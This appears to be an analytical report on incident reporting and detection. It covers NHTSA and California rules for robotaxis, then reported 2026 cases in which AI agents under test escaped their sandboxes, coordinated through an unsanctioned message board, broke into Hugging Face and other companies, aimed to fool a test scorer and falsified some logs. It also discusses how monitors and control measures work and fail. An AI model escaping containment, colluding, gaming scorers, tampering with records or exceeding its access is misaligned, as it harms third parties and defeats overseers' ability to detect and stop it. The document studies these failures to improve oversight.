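The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, has required reports about automated vehicles since 2021. The current rules are in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. According to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley, the amendment kept the order's basic structure and eased some of the duties, despite speculation that the agency would repeal the order.

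The order applies to the companies that NHTSA names in an attached list, including manufacturers of vehicles and equipment, and operators of vehicles with automated driving systems. These systems can do all the driving, at least under some conditions. The order also covers "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays fully engaged.

A crash is any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company's vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything, if its steering, braking or other behaviour contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's impact. The automated system must have been on at some point from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of it. This window prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the system handed over control just before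 the impact.

The deadline depends on how serious the crash was:

- **Five days** after the company learns of the crash, if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Towing a vehicle away also counts if the crash involved a car with an automated driving system.
- **The 15th of the following month** for less serious crashes, which companies must report only for automated driving systems. The damage must be likely to exceed $1,000. Cheaper damage counts too if the company's vehicle was the only one involved, or if it struck another vehicle or an object.

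Under the order, a company is considered to know of a crash as soon as it has information about it from any source, including the press, even if it has not verified the facts. It can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day. The reporting duty runs for three years from April 2025, and in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA asks to extend the approval under which it collects the reports.

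### The blackout under the crash rule

The results below show how the order applies to 20 December. The first two events happened, and the rest are hypothetical. The dates assume that Waymo learned of each event the same day.

| Event | Report due to NHTSA |
|---|---|
| A robotaxi waits in a junction for remote staff, then drives on | None |
| A robotaxi blocks a fire truck without touching it | None |
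| A tow truck removes a stalled robotaxi that has hit nothing | None, because towing counts only after a crash |
| A driver bumps a stopped robotaxi and causes $600 of damage | None |
| A robotaxi bumps a parked car and causes $600 of damage | 15 January 2026 |
| A driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist | 25 December 2025, if someone alleges that the stop contributed |

If no Waymo car hit anything or contributed to a collision that day, the order required no report. If people had been hurt in the fire on Grant Avenue because the truck arrived late, the order still would not have applied, because a vehicle impact would not have caused their injuries. If there had been ten minor collisions at ten dark junctions, NHTSA would have received ten separate reports. The order encourages companies to cross-reference reports about the same crash, but it has no aggregation rule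 to treat several small related events as one reportable event.

The OECD's definition of an AI incident fits the blackout better because it does not require a malfunction, and the cars did what Waymo designed them to do. The event was an incident if the city's streets and fire service count as critical infrastructure, which seems reasonable. The gridlock would probably have happened without any robotaxis, but there would not have been a Waymo in front of the fire truck.

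### The case for counting only crashes

NHTSA's reporting trigger is unusually easy to apply. An impact is a physical event with a time and a place, and a company can usually tell whether one occurred. The company doesn't need to know why the crash happened, because a report is due if the system was on within the time window, whether or not the system caused the crash. The order therefore avoids the problem that an unexplained failure poses for definitions based on cause.

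Crashes are also easier to count and compare than stops. Cars stop at red lights, in traffic jams and to let passengers out, so a rule covering unusual stops would need a minimum duration and a list of exceptions, which companies would interpret differently. NHTSA reports that even in the crash data, companies sometimes recorded Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa. A vaguer category would probably make such errors more common.

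The federal record captures only one of two opposite mistakes. A robotaxi's maker must file a report if the car is not cautious enough and hits something, but usually doesn't have to tell NHTSA when an overly cautious car blocks a street. A company could therefore improve its crash record by making its cars stop more often, even though this would obstruct other road users. There is no evidence that Waymo set its rules with this in mind, but no one could tell from the published numbers whether it did.

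NHTSA reserves the right to consider information about events other than crashes and to open defect investigations, so the order is not its only source of information. After the blackout, the videos would have been hard to miss. But a fleet failure at four in the morning, or in a town with few reporters, might leave no similar public evidence.

### California's rules on stopped cars

California had already seen similar trouble in August 2023, when cars belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, froze at intersections and blocked emergency responders. According to a California Assembly committee paper, the state's only formal tool at the time was to suspend or revoke the company's permit. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues those permits, instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

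After the 2025 blackout, the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission both said they were looking into the event. The DMV was already preparing new regulations, and it announced their adoption in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (28 April 2026). The new rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, hours or area of operation without withdrawing the whole permit.

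California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also defines a "vehicle immobilization" as a stop in an active traffic lane after which a driverless car cannot continue and someone must retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Companies with a permit for driverless testing must report these stops every month, giving the time, the coordinates and how long the car stood there. They must also state on the form whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. This duty began 120 days after the regulations took effect, which would be 26 August 2026 if they took effect on the day of the announcement.

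The testing rules forbid charging the public for rides, so Waymo's paid service comes under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. This article requires a company applying for its first deployment permit to summarise its immobilisations over the previous 12 months.

Even if the monthly form had applied to Waymo's cars on 20 December, it might have missed many of the stops. A car that waited 20 minutes for remote staff to confirm its choice and then drove itself away might not count, because nobody had to retrieve or drive it. But the form also lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" among the ways a car might leave the lane, so the DMV may have meant to include some of these cases. The definition excludes ordinary waiting, which keeps the count manageable, but the problem during the blackout was largely that cars waited too long.

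The form does have one question about fleets, which is whether several cars from the same manufacturer were immobilised at the same time and blocking a lane within 50 metres of each other. The answer would identify a cluster at one junction, but not a hundred cars stalled at a hundred different junctions. DMV staff could still find the wider pattern by plotting the times and coordinates, but a report on the December events would not have been due until mid-January.

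Other provisions are meant for emergencies. From 1 July 2026, companies applying to deploy most driverless cars must certify that they can direct their fleets to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message, and that staff will answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. These would help with a single fire. In a blackout across a third of the city, a car told to leave would still have to cross junctions without working traffic lights, and it might ask for help at each one. The rules on remote staff come closer to addressing the cause of the backlog. They require a company to explain how it decides how many people it needs at any given time, but they don't set a minimum.

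Waymo's cars blocked traffic twice more in 2026, for other reasons. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that cars idling in holiday gridlock in July ran out of charge and held up San Francisco traffic for hours. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service on 18 November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm. *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (Focal News, 2026) adds that state regulators had barred the fleet from California freeways the day before over a series of safety incidents, but Focal News is a small local site and its report needs confirmation.

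An update that helps cars cross dark junctions would not have prevented either stoppage. A register of stopped cars would list all three events, whatever their causes, while the federal crash data would include them only if they also involved a collision. California's definition fits the July event best, because a car with a flat battery certainly needs someone to retrieve it.

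## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days but didn't know who was behind it. OpenAI staff had seen their agents misbehave since May but didn't know that the agents had broken into another company. The two companies linked their investigations on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

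The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, which gives times in UTC. OpenAI has reasons to describe its own mistakes generously, but several details in the report are embarrassing for the company, which makes those details easier to believe.

### The signals OpenAI saw before the break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI switches off some of its usual safeguards for this test to see what a model can do without them. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. But all the agents could reach one internal server that supplied software packages.

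Agents had been misusing that server since the spring. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note there asking for a file it needed for its task but couldn't get. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the server became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had set up. By 26 May agents were also reaching the internet through the server.

Around that date, one OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents going online when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, acknowledges that the company did not yet understand what this meant for its ability to contain the agents. OpenAI describes what the team saw but not what it concluded or whom it told.

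On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were also using the package server as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before, but staff seem to have discovered this only in July.

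Late on 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it stopped working. An alert followed on 5 July, and responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken control of the server. They concluded that the server had been compromised, took it offline, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI also reported the underlying flaw to the company that makes the server software.

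The leaders of this response didn't know about the message board, although two groups of their colleagues had already seen it. The rebuild happened to erase the board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face later published a timeline of the attack. Its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. It starts before the agents got into Hugging Face because the company had recovered logs from an outside computer that they used as a base. According to OpenAI, the agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on Saturday, 11 July, and first ran their own commands on its machines at 16:07 that day.

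Over the weekend the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, which seemed connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to an automated system in which language models sort through security records. The system flagged the break-in by correlating several signals, none of which was decisive alone. OpenAI had failed to do this with its own signals in June and July. Hugging Face was not especially fast, since 57 hours and 36 minutes passed between the first loss of internal data and the last recovered action on Monday. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed it down.

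The investigators then tried to analyse the attacker's logs with commercial language models, but the models refused much of the work because it looked like hacking. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's models. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days.

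Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents and said that it did not know which model powered them and that it had informed law enforcement.

### An inquiry from a customer, and a new alert

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference, lists this contact under 16 July, but the later technical report gives 17 July.

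The disclosure contained hints that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Hugging Face thought the attacker's software was built on a framework for security research, and described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. OpenAI was running a large security test with agents in sandboxes, and 11 days earlier its staff had found that someone had taken over the server those agents shared. However, the description would also have fitted criminals with similar tools. Hugging Face suspected either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely available model that had none.

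At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, about unusual activity by accounts associated with the package server. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included sensor credentials belonging to the monitoring tool.

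The agents set off the alert by attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. OpenAI states that this activity was separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in and did not contribute to them. It reports no alert of its own from 11 to 13 July, when the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, so it discovered the break-in because of the later attack. Without that attack, OpenAI might not have found out until Hugging Face or the police contacted it.

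The events of the previous weeks helped cause the activity on 19 July, even though the two were "separate". Some of the agents active that day used key material that earlier agents had left on the package server, and both sets of activity grew out of tests that shared a server. OpenAI claims only that its agents' attacks on its own systems did not help them get into Hugging Face.

### How the two companies made the link

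On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, in a user's account on a third-party storage service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in, and that its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same third-party account.

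The responders had made contact to warn a possible victim, and they learned from the answer who the attacker was. A credential is a good identifier because it is a long string that is practically never duplicated by chance, so investigators can match it without understanding how either event happened. Comparing descriptions would probably have failed, since OpenAI was looking at misuse of its internal accounts and Hugging Face at an intrusion through its data-processing system.

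The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, where another intruder could have found them too, and Hugging Face was replacing many more as a precaution. The matching credentials therefore did not prove that the two companies were investigating the same incident, and OpenAI says only that the match made this possible.

Some invented figures illustrate how much the other matches added. Suppose that before making contact, OpenAI's staff had put the chance that there was only one incident at 5%. Suppose also that Hugging Face had a 90% chance of having already replaced some of the credentials if there was one incident, and a 10% chance if there were two. The first match then raises the probability of a single incident from 5% to about 32%. If the server's name had an 80% chance of appearing in Hugging Face's records if there was one incident, and a 0.1% chance if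 there were two, the second match raises the probability from 32% to more than 99%. An internal server name is much better evidence than a leaked credential because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use it.

OpenAI announced its agents' involvement the next day, 21 July.

### How long the link took

The delay depends on the starting point. The table gives delays in calendar days and uses 11 July, when the agents first obtained Hugging Face's internal data, as the date of the break-in.

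| Starting point | Days before the break-in | Days until the link |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May: first note on the message board | 60 | 69 |
| 26 May: one team sees the board and the internet access | 46 | 55 |
| 27 June: scanning alert | 14 | 23 |
| 5 July: staff find the compromised server | 6 | 15 |
| 11 July: the break-in | 0 | 9 |
| 13 July: Hugging Face cuts off the agents | | 7 |
| 16 July: Hugging Face's disclosure | | 4 |
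| 17 July: OpenAI's inquiry as a customer | | 3 |
| 19 July: new alert at OpenAI | | 1 |

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI was unaware of the breach for a week, which fits a count from 13 July. Counting from the alert of 19 July is most favorable to OpenAI, because it puts the staff's delay at less than 36 hours.

The longer delays need to be read differently, because nobody could have linked the May observations to a break-in at Hugging Face that had not yet happened. By 5 July, however, OpenAI had three related records: the May observations, the scanning alert and the compromised server. All three involved agents using the same server in ways nobody had intended, and OpenAI could have linked them without information from another company. If it had done so and kept its cybersecurity tests on hold, the runs that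 reached Hugging Face would not have started when they did.

After 11 July, Hugging Face could perhaps have made the link too, because its records contained the name of OpenAI's server, though it is unclear when its staff noticed or recognised the name. The inquiry of 17 July was another opportunity, since the two companies were in contact and each had half of the evidence. But the inquiry was about a customer's data, which gave neither company a reason to compare technical details. The third-party storage service was less able to make the link, since it could have seen only one user's account receiving strange files.

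### Why staff treated each signal as a local fault

On each occasion, OpenAI's staff had an explanation that was at least partly correct. The team that saw the message board in May probably recognized a familiar problem, reward hacking, in which a model earns credit for a task in a way that nobody intended. AI developers have long dealt with it, and OpenAI describes fighting it as a constant effort. An agent that goes online to find a missing file looks like another case of reward hacking, and developers usually handle such cases by repairing the task.

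The June alert was easy to dismiss. Scanning is a serious warning sign on most company networks, but ExploitGym's tasks require agents to attack software, so its operators expect some hostile behaviour. Responders learned that the scanning came from the test, but they had also found that the agents were communicating and moving through the network, which the test did not require. Leaving the run active at that point is hard to defend, even without hindsight.

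In July the fault was easy to locate because a server had failed. Responders found out how agents had taken control of it, and OpenAI closed that route. This is good practice against an outside attacker who needs the route to get in. But these agents came from OpenAI's own tests, and once the tests resumed, new agents would have the same tasks and tendencies, and so the same reasons to look for other routes.

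OpenAI then received Hugging Face's disclosure as news about a supplier. Companies routinely respond to such news by checking whether the supplier has lost any of their data, on the assumption that they may be victims.

The division of responsibility between staff also mattered. OpenAI concedes that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incidents. Security staff were responsible for servers and intruders, and research staff for model behaviour, but the message board involved both.

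A definition based on symptoms could have crossed that boundary. One candidate is "agents under test communicate, or reach the internet, by a route that nobody gave them". The May observations and the June alert would both have met it. Under the OECD's terms, the events before 11 July were at least hazards, and the break-in was an incident because Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. Those terms do not determine whether any law required a report.

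### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text.

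The review is much narrower than an accident inquiry. Its formal period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records the reviewers read date from 7 July or later. It did not cover the events in May, the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, how well the safeguards worked, or the quality of OpenAI's investigation. The review therefore cannot settle whether OpenAI's staff should have caught the agents sooner, and the public depends almost entirely on OpenAI for an answer.

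According to the review, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. Many of them recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

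Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer and fail them for cheating. This finding corrected the usual account, which was that the agents broke in to obtain the solutions to the test. OpenAI (2026) gave that account in its first public statement, on 21 July, and Hugging Face reached the same conclusion in its timeline. But the reviewers found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board, more than two days before the break-in.

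OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check. An agent that simply submitted its answer would have passed, so the break-in gained the agents nothing.

The later account of the motive is more credible because the reviewers could read the agents' reasoning and messages, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the motive from the agents' actions. OpenAI's summary of 26 August also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right answer. Motive matters for detection because it affects where investigators look. Investigators who believed the agents wanted the solutions might have expected the attacks to stop once the agents had them, and might have checked only where solutions were stored.

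The reviewers acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, although about 95% of the agents involved ran on another model, which OpenAI used only for internal research. The reviewers caught their AI assistants making errors and could not rule out deliberate deception, though they saw no specific instance of it.

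They also found that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments. This is hard to reconcile with the statement in OpenAI's report that no such attempt it observed had affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. The two claims may concern different logs. Either way, investigators of similar events should keep records where the agents under investigation cannot reach them.

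### A rare combination or a missed warning

In its report, OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": ExploitGym contained impossible tasks, the models persisted with them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goals. OpenAI also concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

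Both statements could be true, since an unlikely event can still have warning signs. But OpenAI's own evidence makes the first one hard to accept as it stands. Agents had faced impossible tasks in training on 8 and 12 May. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent. Message boards appeared in May and June and returned within a day or so of the tests resuming. When OpenAI later reviewed one training run, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as the training went on. The break-in across another company's platform was new in July, but the conditions that led to it had been present together for weeks.

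Behavior that is rare in a single agent also becomes likely to occur at least once when enough agents run. Suppose each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of meeting all three conditions and starting a message board. Among 30,000 agents, about three should do so, and the probability that none does is about 5%. One board is enough, because the other agents can then find it. These figures are invented, but tens of thousands of agents did run at once.

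The three ingredients also reinforced each other. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, despite many attempts. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task has more reason to persist and to look for help. OpenAI might have found trouble early, with little effort, by watching most closely the agents assigned to those 198 tasks.

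Axios judges that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. "Missed" seems fair for the May observations, although their importance is easier to see in hindsight. The response to the June alert was a clearer failure to act, because the responders understood much of what was happening and let the run continue.

### The changes OpenAI promised

OpenAI's main promise on monitoring concerns the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. One agent had written that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized". That text would have given a monitor plain evidence of the attack. OpenAI already ran such monitors, but it used them mainly for its staff's use of coding agents and much less for research tests. It now wants them to cover every task in which a model can use tools.

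The new procedure has strict time limits:

- The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light.
- The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can stop the experiment.
- If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- OpenAI is also working on a way to stop a test automatically when nobody responds.

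OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so catching the same incident is weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next one. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate with the claim. Agents in a cybersecurity test routinely write about attacks, which could trigger many false alarms, and if most alerts turn out to be harmless, staff will be tempted to dismiss them quickly.

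Better monitoring would not have been enough. The alert of 27 June came 14 days before the break-in, much earlier than OpenAI says its new monitor would have paged staff. Staff investigated the alert and found the message board, but they had no rule requiring a stop after such a finding.

The changes to incident response are therefore probably more important. OpenAI is writing a protocol that will require staff to report certain behaviours to a higher level of authority. These include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which staff had seen by the end of June. The protocol will also specify which teams must take part and who may pause a test or approve resuming it. Under the new 30-minute rule, the on-call staff in June would have had to stop the run unless they could show that the alert was false, and their own investigation had just confirmed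 that it was real.

It is less clear whether the protocol would treat several weak signals together as a strong one. The severity levels apply to behaviours, so if one team saw a minor behaviour in May and a different team saw another in June, both could still receive low grades. OpenAI has promised to centralise its response, which should make it more likely that the same people see both. The planned triggers include coordination across separate runs of agents, but OpenAI has not described a rule for combining separate reports by its own staff.

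## The search for similar incidents at other laboratories

When OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, other AI companies learned what to look for in their own files. A look-back search checks old records for the pattern of a newly understood incident, in case it happened earlier and nobody noticed. Over about the next two months, such searches and the press reports that followed revealed break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Several had happened before the one at Hugging Face.

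### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The runs that mattered were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online. By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents:

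- In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It carried on after recognising in its written reasoning that the company was real.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
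- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of the runs at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, so ordinary spot checks were unlikely to find them.

The search still missed a case, a break-in from January by an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's staff found it in August, in a batch the search had left out, while collecting transcripts for METR to review. Anthropic explains that it had relied on an AI agent for the search because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The choice of records probably mattered too. The search covered runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have got online, but since at least January the company had been wrong about which tests were online.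 CDC's vaping definition had a similar weakness.

For the second search, Anthropic gathered about 481 million transcripts, many of them from outside cybersecurity, and scanned them for signs of actual internet access, such as public web addresses. That left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. One person spending ten minutes on each would have needed more than 800 working years. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

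This result is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. Anthropic already knew about the four incidents, so finding them again doesn't show how well the search detects unfamiliar ones. The company also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Claude flagged that transcript in the second search, but similar reasoning in another transcript might have misled it.

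### The other cases and their dates

The Meta case became public through the press. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model had entered another firm's systems and changed them. According to Reuters (2026), on 5 August Meta confirmed a break-in and blamed an error by Irregular, an outside company that tests models for security risks. Anthropic had named the same contractor a week earlier. OpenAI (2026) had reported on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test.

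Google's case took longer to come out. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that the company confirmed it on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal article. In May, during another Irregular test, Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems. It guessed a password in one case and used credentials it found in public repositories in the other two. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* adds that, according to Google, the model stopped each time after realising that the services were real.

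The Medicare case happened in an internal OpenAI test that did not involve Irregular. An agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It opened non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament.

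| Case | Event | Discovered | Affected parties told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of the three reached) | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| OpenAI, Irregular test | Not published | By 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
| Meta | Not published | By late July | Not published | 5 August |
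| Google | May | By late July | By 18 September | 18 September |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August |

The date of the fourth Anthropic disclosure comes from Infosecurity Magazine. The late July dates for Meta and Google are based on Irregular's statement that it told all the affected laboratories then, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Either company could have known earlier.

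Only the British institute detected its case as it happened. The two breached organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything, and neither had the Australian agency that runs the Medicare portal.

### The contractor the laboratories shared

Irregular built the tests in all four Anthropic incidents and in the Meta, Google and OpenAI cases in which models left a test by accident. Nobody disputes that models could reach the internet from Irregular's test environments when they were not supposed to. Irregular also accepts that it gave a fictional target a name that matched a real web domain.

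It is less clear who made the underlying mistake. Meta and OpenAI call it a misconfiguration, while Anthropic also refers to a misunderstanding with its partner. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites an unnamed source who said the access was there to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures. The difference matters for prevention because checking the settings against the plan will catch a wrong setting, but it won't help if the two companies have different plans.

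The number of incidents is also disputed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the later disclosures all concern the issue Anthropic had already disclosed and are "not materially separate incidents". It traces the issue to a single test scenario. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who replied that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

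Woodward has the better argument. Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios, and only one involved the matching name. The laboratories' counts add up to nine: four from Anthropic, three from Google, and one each from Meta and OpenAI. The number of organisations breached is different, since Irregular acknowledges that models from several customers attacked the same real site. Irregular has given no total, and it declined to say whether the fault had affected any other clients, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

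This was a common-cause failure. The laboratories' tests shared a fault, the open connection, and no laboratory's break-in triggered another's. Closing the connection would have prevented all nine. One of them contained a short cascade, in which Mythos 5's package ran on the security company's scanner and the stolen credentials gave access to further systems.

In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had treated the real internet as part of the exercise. By September it had decided that this description was too generous. When its researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped on its own, but that may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most of the re-runs. Isolating the machines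 from the internet would therefore remove this opportunity but not the models' tendency to take similar ones.

No single laboratory could have seen the cluster, because each held only its own transcripts. Google's staff could have found three strange runs in May without learning that Claude had done something similar in January. Only Irregular worked with all four companies, and Anthropic says Irregular didn't know about the open connection until Anthropic found it during its review.

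Irregular says in its defence that the break-ins occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that logs from hacking tests are full of suspicious activity anyway. This reasonably explains why reading the logs failed, but an engineer could have found the shared fault without them by trying to open an outside website from a test machine before the tests began.

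Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July and mentioned related incidents at other laboratories. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face had therefore led, eight days later, to news of another break-in by OpenAI's own models. That news came about six months after the January incident, but only six days after Anthropic began its search.

### The British tests in July

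The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

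AISI had connected the agents to the internet on purpose, so the contractor's fault played no part. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving through an anonymity network and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on 25 July. AISI concedes that it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran.

Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but this is not a failure rate for products on the market, because AISI had instructed the agents to attack a simulated network and had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests in the public versions. The agents had no explicit rules about how they could use the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to conclude that the task had no solution within its limits. AISI adds that this does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way with all the instructions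 they needed.

The average also hides large differences between models. Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other, out of 43 and 35 attempts respectively. The other five models had none in 44 attempts. Even the 21% rate for Mythos 5 is hard to interpret, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents used them. One bad run can therefore lead to several more, so repeating the test might give a very different percentage.

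### More incidents, or more searching

The public learned of all these cases between 30 July and late September, but the events go back to January, so the sudden rise in known cases mainly reflects the search for them. OpenAI's search is especially large. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, and has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

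The actual number of incidents may be rising too. Anthropic has run cybersecurity tests since February 2025, and its earliest known incident dates from January 2026. If its second search went back to the first tests, older models either caused no such incidents or caused less serious ones. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not seen such behaviour, though it was still auditing its past tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review goes back only to November 2025, so it won't show how often incidents happened before then.

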